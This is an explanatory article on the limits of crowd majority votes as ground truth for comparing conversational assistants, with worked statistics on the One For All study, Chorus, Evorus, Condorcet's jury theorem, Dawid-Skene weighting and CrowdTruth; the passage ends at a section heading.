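# Crowd Majority Votes as Ground Truth for Comparing Conversational Assistants, and the Limits of Choosing One Best Response

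## Comparing assistants by asking people

A conversational assistant is a program that takes a question or request in everyday language and replies in kind. Examples include Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, and chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are systems that learn to generate text by training on huge amounts of it. People who build assistants, or software that picks among them, need to know which ones give better answers. Researchers often find out by showing several answers to a group of people, asking each person to pick the best one, and treating the majority's choice as the correct answer.

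Suppose someone asks "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" and four assistants reply:

- A: "Yes, it will rain in Leeds tomorrow."
- B: "Expect showers over Leeds tomorrow, mostly after lunch."
- C: "It will rain in Bristol tomorrow."
- D: "Sorry, I don't know that one."

A and B answer the question. C is about the wrong city, and D is unhelpful. Competing replies to one question, like these four, are called *candidate responses*.

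### Why there is no answer key

A program can grade the answers to some questions. For "What is the capital of France?", it can look for the word "Paris" in the reply. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) notes that evaluators often score question-answering systems this way, by measuring an exact match or the overlap with the correct answer. The method fails in open conversation because a question has many possible good replies and the test data typically contain only one.

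If A is the reference answer to the Leeds question, C shares five of its six words with A, while B shares only two of its eight ("Leeds" and "tomorrow"). A program that counts shared words would therefore rank C, a forecast for the wrong city, above B, a good answer. Widely used automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are more refined versions of this count, and Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which these metrics correlated only very weakly with human judgment. In *Chorus* (2013), Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues objected that comparison with reference answers fails when a dialogue leaves the expected path, even if the reply is valid.

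Evaluators at first brought volunteers into a laboratory to solve tasks with a spoken dialogue system. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes the later move to platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay people, called *crowd workers*, to do small jobs. It cites experiments in which the quality of the evaluation came close to that in a laboratory once enough people took part. For *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), 1,085 crowd workers on the platform Prolific earned $1.75 per example and had seven minutes for each one. Every worker had at least 500 earlier jobs and a 99 percent approval rate.

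Crowd workers are a compromise. Trained experts agree with one another more and detect smaller differences between systems, according to Smith and colleagues, but they are hard to recruit, which makes a study hard to repeat. Neither group necessarily resembles the assistant's intended users. For example, a worker paid a few cents to judge a forecast for Leeds may never have been to the city, and may care less about whether the forecast is clear than someone packing for a trip there.

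### From votes to a gold label

A researcher shows the four replies to five crowd workers and tells each to pick exactly one, even if they like several or none. This is a *forced single choice*. Three workers pick A and two pick B. Under a *majority vote*, a reply wins when more than half of the workers pick it, so A becomes the *gold label*, the answer that counts as correct when the researcher scores a system. If the workers had split two, two and one, no reply would have had a majority, which is called a *split vote*.

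Repeating the procedure over many questions produces an answer key. A system's *agreement score* is the share of questions on which its pick matches the gold label. On the Leeds question, a system that picks B gets no credit, the same as one that picks D.

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 recent papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people judged longer machine-written texts. The papers most often used three judges. Only around 30 percent explained how they resolved disagreements. Among the methods they named, majority vote was the most common at 38 percent, compared with 24 percent for averaging.

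An evaluator can also use *select-all*, which asks each worker to mark every response they find acceptable, possibly none. The responses a worker considers reasonable form that worker's *response set*, a term that *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts with the forced choice. For the Leeds question, most response sets would presumably contain A and B. With four responses, a forced choice has four possible outcomes per worker, while select-all has 2⁴ = 16, because each response can be either marked or unmarked. The forced choice records less information when a worker would have marked two responses or none.

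People are slow and cost money, and many evaluators now replace them with an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates or compares responses. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an LLM judge as a function that takes the item being judged and a context supplied by the evaluator, and returns a verdict. Such a model can recognize that B answers the question although B shares few words with A, and it can apply the same instructions to any number of replies. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* and found that fewer than 1 percent used an LLM judge before 2023, compared with 46 percent in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2025.

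Human votes still matter because evaluators use them to test LLM judges. Evaluators usually collect several human ratings per item, merge them into a gold label, and measure how often the judge agrees with it. A fault in the gold labels therefore distorts the choice of judge and every comparison researchers make with that judge. Yang and colleagues found this check in only 16 percent of the 2025 papers.

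### Votes in a live conversation

Chorus, an assistant that Lasecki and colleagues presented in 2013, used crowd votes to choose its replies before such votes became a scoring method. The user saw a single chat partner, but several crowd workers read each message, proposed replies and voted on one another's proposals. The software sent a reply when a majority of the connected workers backed it. If a worker disconnected, that worker's votes lapsed, so nobody could back a poor reply and then leave to reduce the number of votes it needed.

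The design relied on the idea that people are generally better at recognizing a correct answer than at producing one. It also relied on paying workers, who received 20 points for any interaction, 1,000 for supporting a reply that went on to win, and 3,000 for proposing the winner, with 1,000 points worth one cent. Because the larger rewards depended on agreement, a worker did best by backing whatever the others would back. That would usually be a good reply, but the scheme didn't guarantee it.

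In a test with 12 users, four of the researchers sorted 960 messages by hand and judged 88.3 percent to be on topic. The workers accepted 68.6 percent of the messages, and 95.6 percent of those that reached the user were on topic, so the vote helped. But the same figures imply that about 72 percent of the rejected messages were on topic too. Losing the vote was therefore a weak sign that a message was wrong, though some of the rejected messages were no doubt repetitive or late. Similarly, in an early trial reported in *Real-Time Conversational Crowd Assistants* (Lasecki, 2013), the crowd filtered out 53.1 percent of 371 proposals, either because they were irrelevant or because another proposal won. The team then added software that grouped similar suggestions, to help workers converge when several valid replies were available.

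When Chorus opened to the public in 2016, its builders lowered the voting threshold to 40 percent of the workers present. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) describes the first month, in which 59 users held 320 conversations. The workers often could not agree on matters of opinion. One user asked who should be the Democratic candidate for president and received two replies for Bernie Sanders and one for Hillary Clinton. The user could see that several people were talking, which spoiled the illusion of a single assistant but did little other harm.

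Evorus, a successor to Chorus, added chatbots to the pool. Programs now proposed replies next to the workers, and the workers could vote a reply up or down. Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018), in *Evorus*, gave an upvote a weight of 1 and a downvote a weight of 0.5. With *u* upvotes, *d* downvotes and *n* active workers, Evorus sent a reply when

*u* − 0.5*d* ≥ 0.4*n*.

With five workers, the threshold was 2, so a reply could go out with two upvotes, which is less than a majority. A single downvote raised the requirement to three upvotes. As soon as a reply went out, the software cleared the remaining candidates from the workers' screens.

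A low bar for accepting replies suits a live chat, where a passable answer now is more useful than a perfect one in five minutes, but it also lets through replies that ignore the conversation. One of the first four chatbots in Evorus chose its replies at random from 13 stock phrases. While a chatbot's reply needed only one vote, workers accepted 41.67 percent of this bot's proposals, more than they accepted from any of the other three bots, though far below the 72.04 percent they accepted from people. A stock phrase such as "Can you provide some more details?" is a tolerable reply to many questions. After the researchers raised the requirement to two votes, a bot that reused old human replies overtook it. The votes measured whether a reply was acceptable, and the ranking of the bots depended on how many votes the researchers required.

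Evorus also used votes on live replies as labels. Its builders wanted a program to cast some of the votes, so they trained it on votes from the earlier Chorus conversations, which they treated as gold-standard labels. They recognized that a reply without enough votes was not necessarily poor, since the conversation might have moved on. They therefore counted an unsent reply as a bad example only if at least one worker had voted it down, which left them with 674 bad examples and 1,682 good ones. A forced single choice offers no such safeguard because it has no downvote, so when a worker picks one reply, the data do not distinguish among the others.

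Crowd votes can be used to grade a program as well as train it. *One Agent Too Many* (Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024), which cites Chorus as earlier work, used the majority vote of five workers as the ground truth for a system that chooses among commercial assistants. In a live chat, it doesn't matter whether the user gets reply A or B as long as they learn about the rain, but when votes are used for scoring, the reply that loses is counted as wrong.

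### Many votes on one question, or one vote on each

Public websites that compare chatbots also rely on votes, but their results are a different kind of evidence. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues introduced in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) as an open platform for ranking language models by human preference. A visitor writes a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes. The site reveals the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Rating methods such as Elo, which comes from chess, then combine the votes into a score for each model. By the spring of 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

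Each visitor votes once, on their own question, so no question has a majority vote or a gold label. The votes are informative only in aggregate, as a ranking of the models. In the item-level design, by contrast, several workers judge the same item. Clarke and colleagues used five workers per question, and *Contextualized Evaluations* used three.

A researcher who collects 1,000 votes by having five workers judge each of 200 questions gets up to 200 gold labels, fewer if some votes split, and can see how far the workers agreed on each question. Other researchers can score a new system against those labels without collecting new votes, as long as the system chooses among the same candidate responses. A website that collects 1,000 votes from visitors who each ask one question might find that model X beat model Y 600 times. The totals don't show whether Y won the other 400 because it answered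 better or because the two answers were equally good and the visitor had to pick one. The site also needs new votes to rank a third model.

The pooled design has advantages. It covers five times as many questions for the same number of votes, and the person who wanted the answer judges it. Its conclusion is also more modest, that people tend to prefer one model to another, whereas a gold label marks one reply to a particular question as correct and the other three as incorrect.

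There are three reasons to doubt such a claim. The vote may be unreliable, because A may have won three to two by luck and another five workers might not pick it. The vote may also be biased, if A gained from being listed first or from carrying the name of an assistant the workers already liked. Finally, there may be no single best response, since both A and B would have told the traveler to pack an umbrella.

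## From five votes to an accuracy score: the One For All study

Clarke and colleagues published *One Agent Too Many* in 2024, but the work dates from before large language models became standard in voice assistants. A sample answer in the crowd workers' instructions gives the date as 5 April 2019. At that time, each assistant handled some kinds of request well and others poorly, and people had to learn which one to use for each kind. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and Ford, built a program called One For All to choose the assistant for the user.

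One For All sent each question to four assistants at once: Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant, Houndify (a platform from the company SoundHound for adding voice control to devices) and Adasa, an assistant for Ford cars. It then turned the question and each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Finally it returned the reply closest to the question. For a question *q* and replies *r*₁ to *r*₄, it picked the reply with the smallest distance

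‖*e*(*q*) − *e*(*r*ᵢ)‖,

where *e* stands for the embedding. If the question is "What is the weather outside?", the reply "The weather outside is delightful" should lie close to it and "Sorry, I don't know how to help with that" much further away.

The method needs no training and no knowledge of how the assistants work inside, so the researchers could easily add or drop an assistant. But a response can be close in meaning to a question without answering it. *One Agent To Rule Them All* (Clarke, Peper and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same system, gives the example of "Weather information is currently unavailable" as a response to a question about the weather.

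In a first test, 19 participants tried One For All and a version in which they chose the assistant themselves. They judged that One For All handled 71 percent of their requests correctly, compared with 57 percent for the version with manual choice. The researchers then wanted to measure how often One For All picked the right reply out of the four, so they needed someone to judge which reply was right.

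### Where the questions came from

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the questions and earned $0.12 for every five. The task took 30 seconds on average, which comes to $14.40 an hour if that time covered all five questions. Clarke and colleagues call the rate commensurate with the US minimum wage, though the federal minimum is $7.25 an hour. They don't report how much they paid the workers who later voted on the replies.

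The researchers gave workers two kinds of prompt from *Data Collection for a Production Dialogue System* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). A scenario prompt describes a situation, such as wanting to know your bank balance, and asks for five creative ways of putting the request to an assistant. A paraphrase prompt supplies a sentence, such as "What is the balance of my bank account?", and asks for five rewordings. Either way, the workers invent requests that they don't need answered. When Kang and colleagues took the starting sentences from a test set consisting mainly of real users' questions, a program trained on the rewordings recognized the purpose of 83 percent of unseen test requests. The figure was 75 percent when engineers had made the sentences up, so invented prompts evidently miss some of the ways people really ask for things.

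Clarke and colleagues chose the topics based on what the four assistants could do, and checked the questions by hand. Half of the 320 questions were about cars, on subjects such as fuel level, cruise control and lane keeping. The rest came from eight other domains, with 20 questions each. The researchers wanted to use One For All in cars, and Ford sponsored the work. They also wanted to see whether One For All would make mistakes when the general-purpose assistants attempted car questions that Adasa could answer better.

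### What the workers saw

Five workers judged each item, for 1,600 votes in all. Each worker saw the question and the replies in random order, without the assistants' names, and marked the reply that gave the "most appropriate" answer. The form accepted only one mark because One For All returns a single reply, and Clarke and colleagues wanted the people setting its standard to make the same kind of choice. The researchers recognized that this ignored other acceptable replies, so they ran a second round of quality ratings.

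They also told the workers that they did not need to look up whether a reply was correct. They probably had no alternative, since a worker at home can't check how much fuel is in a stranger's tank. But a gold label in this study therefore marks the reply that looks most like an answer, and that reply could be false.

The worked example in the instructions shows this. The question is about tomorrow's weather in Boston, and the researchers ticked two of the five sample replies, one forecasting snow and the other hot, sunny weather. Both address the question, though they can't both be true. The three crossed-out replies are two refusals and a forecast for Detroit, with a note that the location is wrong. A careful worker would conclude that relevance is what counts and that two replies can both pass, but the form allowed only one choice. The instructions also tell workers to ignore details such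 as location and date, which might puzzle them, because the Detroit forecast was rejected for its location.

### The scores

The researchers measured how often each system agreed with the crowd and called this score accuracy. They tried One For All with three kinds of embedding. The best version used the Universal Sentence Encoder and agreed with the crowd on 70 percent of the items, while the other two agreed on 64 and 60 percent. They scored each assistant on its own by counting how often its reply was the gold label.

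| Domain | Items | One For All (best version) | Alexa | Google | Houndify | Adasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 160 | 78% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Weather | 20 | 60% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 0% |
| Time | 20 | 55% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Directions | 20 | 50% | 10% | 45% | 35% | 10% |
| Stocks | 20 | 55% | 35% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Date | 20 | 55% | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0% |
| Travel | 20 | 85% | 35% | 60% | 0% | 5% |
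| Flights | 20 | 85% | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0% |
| Restaurants | 20 | 55% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| **All** | 320 | 70% | 11% | 21% | 18% | 50% |

The table shows that Adasa was nearly unbeatable on cars and useless for almost everything else, although its score in the bottom row was more than twice Google Assistant's. A team from Michigan and Ford built Adasa solely to explain and control driver-assistance features, after studying more than 9,000 customer-service cases (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018, *Adasa*). It could also read signals from the car. For the One For All study, the researchers rebuilt it and added subjects such as fuel level and navigation.

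A question in Clarke and colleagues' 2022 dataset shows how this helped Adasa. Someone asked how many miles they could go before running out of gas. Adasa used the car's fuel economy to calculate an answer of 532 miles. Alexa and Google Assistant quoted websites about cars in general, and Houndify replied "Didn't get that!"

Even so, to earn its 99 percent agreement, Adasa only had to look better than three assistants that knew nothing about the car, so the figure does not mean that it answered 99 percent of car questions correctly. When Lin and colleagues tested the original version on the road with 15 drivers, it responded correctly to a little over 77 percent of their requests. The two figures come from different questions and different versions, so the gap between them is weak evidence of progress.

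### How the mix of questions decides the totals

Because half of the items were about cars, each total in the table is an average of two very different numbers. Outside cars, Adasa's reply was the gold label for 3 of 160 questions, or 2 percent, and Google Assistant's for 65, or 41 percent. If *w* is the share of car questions in the test, their totals are

Adasa: 99*w* + 2(1 − *w*)

Google Assistant: 1*w* + 41(1 − *w*)

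At *w* = 0.5, Adasa beats Google Assistant by 50 percent to 21, but Google Assistant wins when car questions make up less than about 28 percent of the total. If all nine domains had equal weight, Adasa would fall from first to last of the four assistants, with 13 percent, behind Google Assistant at 36, Houndify at 32 and Alexa at 20. One For All would get 64. The researchers' weighting may well be better for someone choosing an assistant for a car, but readers can't tell from the totals alone how much the results depend on it.

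Clarke and colleagues write that One For All did better than any single assistant outside the restaurant domain, but their own table shows that Adasa did better on cars. Adasa agreed with the crowd 99 percent of the time there and One For All 78 percent, a difference of about 33 questions in the largest domain of the test. In restaurants, the exception they do mention, Houndify was ahead by one question, 12 to 11. The claim is true of the other seven domains and of the overall total. Perhaps the researchers meant only the general-purpose assistants, though they don't say so.

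The result on cars reflects poorly on One For All because Adasa's reply was always available to it, yet it still failed to choose the crowd's favorite for more than one car question in five. The researchers describe seven similar failures, which they attribute to unfamiliar abbreviations and to long replies to short questions. When asked "Can you explain LKA?", Adasa properly described the lane-keeping system, but One For All returned Houndify's "Didn't get that".

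A much simpler program could have matched One For All by sending every car question to Adasa and everything else to Google Assistant. Going by the percentages, it would have agreed with the crowd on 158 car questions and 65 others, or 223 out of 320, which is also 70 percent. This assumes the program could always recognize a car question, and a real one would make some mistakes. Still, much of One For All's total seems to come from half of the questions having an obvious specialist. Choosing among replies helped more on the 160 questions that weren't about cars, where One For All agreed with the crowd on 100 and Google Assistant, the best of the four, agreed on 65.

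### What 20 questions can show

The scores for the smaller domains rest on 20 questions each, so one question is worth five percentage points. With another 20 questions of the same kind, the scores would have come out differently. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a score *p* on *n* questions it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

One For All scored 55 percent on restaurants. With *p* = 0.55 and *n* = 20, the standard error is 11 percentage points. The textbook 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 33 to 77 percent.

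Even that is too optimistic for small tests, according to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval when *n* is large.) In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula breaks down completely at the extremes. Adasa scored 0 out of 20 on weather, which gives a standard error of zero, as though nobody could doubt that it would fail every weather question ever asked. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96:

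(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± (*z*/2*n*)√(4*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

By this formula, Adasa's true score on weather could be anything from 0 to 16 percent. On restaurants, One For All's score lies between 34 and 74 percent and Houndify's between 39 and 78, so Houndify's lead, which the researchers acknowledge as an exception, could easily be chance. On cars, with 160 questions, One For All's score lies between 71 and 84 percent and Adasa's between 96 and nearly 100, so Adasa's lead is solid, but the researchers leave this exception out.

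Overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference is due to chance, particularly when two systems answer the same questions. A more sensitive test uses only the questions where one system agreed with the crowd and the other did not. If the systems were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss. On travel, One For All beat Google Assistant by 17 to 12. At best for One For All, they differed on five questions and it agreed with the crowd on all five. But five tosses of a fair coin all come out the same 1 time in 16, which is too often to meet the conventional threshold of 1 in 20. Of the seven small domains where One For All led, only flights, where it beat Houndify by 17 to 10, could pass this test against the best single assistant.

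When all 160 questions outside cars are pooled, One For All's lead over Google Assistant, 100 to 65, is too large to attribute to chance, whichever questions they differed on, as long as the questions are independent. They may not be, because each worker wrote five questions from a prompt and some are bound to be near-copies. The sample questions about time in the appendix include requests for the time in San Jose, Tanzania, New York and the eastern time zone. An assistant that can handle one of these can probably handle the others, so 20 such questions provide less information than 20 unrelated ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore this kind of clustering are too narrow on small tests, and the same must be true of the intervals above.

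### The missing rule for split votes

These calculations also assume the gold labels are valid. Clarke and colleagues do not explain, in the main text or the appendices, what they did when no reply had a majority.

One For All seems to have given each of its 320 questions exactly one gold label, because the four assistants' percentages add up to 100 in every domain except cars, where rounding makes the total 101. This suggests that the study had some way of resolving split votes. It is hard to believe that all 320 questions produced a majority, although this is possible in principle because five workers always produce one if only two replies attract votes. For seven questions, the winning reply was a refusal or an admission of failure, presumably because no assistant had offered anything better, and it's unclear why three out of five workers would choose the same one.

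The researchers may have accepted whichever reply had the most votes, drawn lots, collected extra votes or replaced the question. If the most votes were enough, a reply preferred by two of the five workers counted as ground truth just as a unanimous favorite did, and One For All lost a point for disagreeing with those two people. For their 2022 dataset, Clarke and colleagues did report that 1,186 of the 1,850 test questions had a reply with at least three of the five votes, and they scored their systems only on those.

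## What a majority vote measures and how far to trust it

Any one crowd worker can misread a question or click on the wrong line, so researchers ask several and count the votes. How much this helps depends on how often each worker is right. Suppose that *n* workers judge a question, that *n* is an odd number, and that each of them picks the right response with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that a particular group of *k* workers is right and everyone else is wrong is *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(*n*, *k*) ways to form such a group. The right response wins when *k* is more than half of *n*, so its chance of winning is

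*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. With five workers, it takes three, four or five correct votes to make a majority, which leaves

*P* = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

Suppose five workers vote independently and each is right 70 percent of the time. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 31, 36 and 17 percent, so the majority is right 84 percent of the time.

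| Chance that one worker is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. If each voter's chance of being right is above one half, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and the majority of a very large group is almost certainly right. If that chance is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best jury is a single person. For example, if 60 percent of workers believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a majority vote among 25 of them will choose Sydney 85 percent of the time.

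The theorem assumes that workers do better than chance, that one answer is right, and that workers' errors are independent of each other, which is the easiest assumption to overlook. If two responses are equally good, the second assumption fails and the votes may split between them.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose every worker is fooled on one question in five, for example by a false reply that sounds confident, and is right 87.5 percent of the time on the rest. Each worker is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right on 79 percent of the questions instead of 84. With 25 workers the formula predicts 98 percent, but the real figure is 80, and adding more workers can't raise it because they would all be fooled on the same questions.

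*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), which presents a method for combining votes, defends the assumption that workers vote independently by noting that they generally don't know each other and often live far apart. Such workers are unlikely to talk each other into an answer, but they can easily make the same mistake separately when they all read the same instructions and the same four replies, which they can't check.

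### Majorities, pluralities and split votes

Condorcet's theorem concerns a choice between two options, so all the wrong votes go to the same option. With four replies, the wrong votes can be divided among three. Suppose each worker has a 40 percent chance of picking the right reply and a 20 percent chance of picking each of the other three. Among five workers, the right reply then gets a majority 32 percent of the time and a wrong reply gets one 17 percent of the time. In the other 51 percent of cases, no reply gets a majority.

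A reply has a *plurality* if it gets more votes than any other, even if it gets less than half. In this example, a very large crowd would give the right reply about 40 percent of its votes, which is a secure plurality but not a majority. A researcher who required a majority would conclude that the crowd was undecided, even though it had clearly favored the right reply.

The simplest way to deal with split votes is to discard them. In the example, 65 percent of the remaining labels would be right, but half of the questions would be gone. Clarke and colleagues lost 36 percent of the test questions in their 2022 dataset this way. The remaining questions are the ones people agree on easily, so the score may not apply to the discarded ones.

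Another option is to accept a plurality and break ties at random. This keeps every question, but only 51 percent of the labels in the example would be right. A system that always chose correctly would be marked wrong about half the time.

A researcher can also send a split question to more workers, but this costs money, and each extra vote adds less than the one before. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured the effect on three collections of conversations that people had labeled for emotion. In one collection, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.583 nats (a unit of information) and the second by 0.221. In the other two, the second additional vote also reduced the error by less than half as much as the first. If the workers really are divided, more votes will confirm the split rather than produce a clear majority.

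### Giving reliable workers more weight

A majority vote counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way to tell them apart without knowing the right answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from the answers on record. Their method estimates the right answers from how reliable each worker seems, then uses those answers to re-estimate each worker's reliability, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

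Take 20 questions with two replies each, and five workers called Ann, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eve. A simplified version of the method goes like this:

1. Use the majority vote as a first guess at all 20 answers.
2. Score the workers against that guess. Suppose Ann and Ben each match it on 18 questions, or 90 percent, and the other three on 12, or 60 percent.
3. Vote again, giving a worker who is right with probability *p* a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Ann and Ben now have a weight of 2.2 each and the others 0.4. On question 20, Ann and Ben picked reply A and the others picked B. B won the first vote by three to two, but A wins the weighted vote by 4.4 to 1.2. Suppose no other answer changes.
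4. Score the workers again. Ann and Ben rise to 19 out of 20 and the others fall to 11, which makes the weights 2.9 and 0.2. A third vote produces the same answers as the second, so the procedure stops.

The weights come from multiplying probabilities. If A and B were equally likely at first, the odds for A in step 3 are (0.9/0.1)² ÷ (0.6/0.4)³, or 24 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of votes. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes the method as a weighted vote.

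The full method keeps the probabilities instead of choosing one answer per question, so question 20 would count as 96 percent A. It also replaces each worker's single score with a table called a *confusion matrix*. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the table contains the probability that the worker gives each label when a particular label is the true one. The table can describe a worker who accepts nearly every reply, good or bad. But each label has to mean the same thing for every question, as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" do. "The second reply on the list" means something different for every question, so a study like Clarke and colleagues' would do better with one score per worker.

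Researchers still use the method, on language models as well as people. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to merge two models' labels, starting from examples that humans had labeled. Without those human labels, the method can only score workers by how much they agree with one another. If Carla, Dev and Eve had copied all their votes from one bad source, they would have won every majority and scored 100 percent in step 2. The method would then have given their votes more weight than Ann's and Ben's. Like Condorcet's theorem, the method assumes that workers' errors are independent.

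### Labels that a majority vote misses

Both methods so far look for one answer and discard the rest. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, tested an alternative called CrowdTruth, which treats disagreement among workers as information about the item. Workers could give each item several labels. A label's CrowdTruth score is its vote count divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts for all the labels.

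In their example, ten workers describe a sound. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". The squares of these counts add up to 40, so "animal" scores 5/√40 = 0.79 and "dog barking" scores 3/√40 = 0.47. A majority vote that requires at least half of the workers keeps only "animal". CrowdTruth keeps every label that scores above a threshold the researcher chooses, so at 0.4 it would also keep "dog barking", the more informative description.

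The researchers compared the two methods on four tasks. Workers identified the medical relation between two terms in a sentence (such as a drug and the disease it treats), matched tweets to news events, highlighted the words for events in news sentences, and supplied keywords for sounds. *Precision* is the share of a method's accepted labels that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all correct labels that the method accepts. The table shows three of the tasks.

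| Task | Workers per item | Majority vote: precision | Majority vote: recall | CrowdTruth: precision | CrowdTruth: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | 15 | 92.4% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 96.2% |
| Events in tweets | 7 | 98.4% | 88.5% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Events in news sentences | 15 | 98.5% | 37.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% |

When a majority accepted a label, it was nearly always correct, but in the news task the majority missed more than 60 percent of the correct labels. Each worker could highlight up to 30 expressions, so half of the workers rarely highlighted the same word, even when it described an event. The best CrowdTruth threshold for this task was 0.05, which accepts almost anything that a worker highlighted. Workers' labels for sounds also varied. One worker heard a balloon popping where another heard a gunshot, and the researchers considered both reasonable.

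The comparison somewhat favors CrowdTruth. The researchers picked the threshold that worked best for it on each task, while the majority vote's threshold was fixed at one half. Where the crowd and the experts disagreed, one of the researchers decided who was right. When they used the experts' labels alone as the truth, the majority vote did about as well as CrowdTruth on medical relations, though it still did worse on news events and sounds. CrowdTruth's advantage is therefore convincing when many labels can apply to one item, but doubtful when the definition of a correct label is strict.

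Adding workers also improved CrowdTruth's results, which leveled off at about five workers per item for tweets, eight for medical relations and ten for news events. Results for sounds were still improving at ten. If open questions follow the same pattern as sounds and news events, five votes are too few to reveal all the replies that people would accept.

### Why workers disagree

Whether a researcher should keep a minority vote depends on why the worker cast it. The worker may have been careless, the question may have been unclear, or the worker may have wanted different things in an answer than most workers did.

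Carelessness can affect a large part of a crowd. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowd workers but still pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 and were right 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for crowd workers who called themselves experts in English. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference. If the figures are right, though, matching one student would take a majority vote of five such workers, which would be right 82 percent of the time.

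Even a minority of careless workers can make a majority vote much less accurate. Suppose three workers are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 78 percent of the time. If two more workers join and click at random among four replies, the majority of the five is right only 55 percent of the time.

Unclear questions and differences in taste affect judgments of assistants more than one might expect. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that developers use to train and test language models. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness. Annotators preferred different responses, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref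 and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why people had disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
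| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The remaining causes involved refusals. In one unclear request, a user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one response the assistant introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both are sensible readings of the request. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, the annotators had to choose between a 356-word response and a 53-word one. A person who wants a quick opinion and one who wants to think it through will choose differently, and neither is wrong.

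These percentages are rough because deciding why other people disagreed takes judgment. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs, their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the finding that taste and unclear requests cause much of the disagreement does not depend on the exact percentages.

The pattern of votes gives some indication of why workers disagree. A careless worker disagrees with others on all kinds of questions, an unclear question divides even careful workers, and a worker with a firm preference departs from the majority consistently, for instance by always choosing the shorter reply. Asking the same worker again a week later would also help, because a preference should recur and a random click probably won't. Dumitrache and colleagues removed workers whose agreement with the others was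 unusually low for the task. This removes people who click at random, but it can also remove people with sincere but unusual preferences.

The gold label preserves none of these distinctions. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, which makes annotators look more united than they were. Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models, programs that learn from such votes to score responses, favored one response about as strongly when annotators had been divided as when they had agreed. This was true even of models trained on every individual vote, so keeping the votes is not enough if the scoring method still assumes a single winner.

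### More questions or more workers

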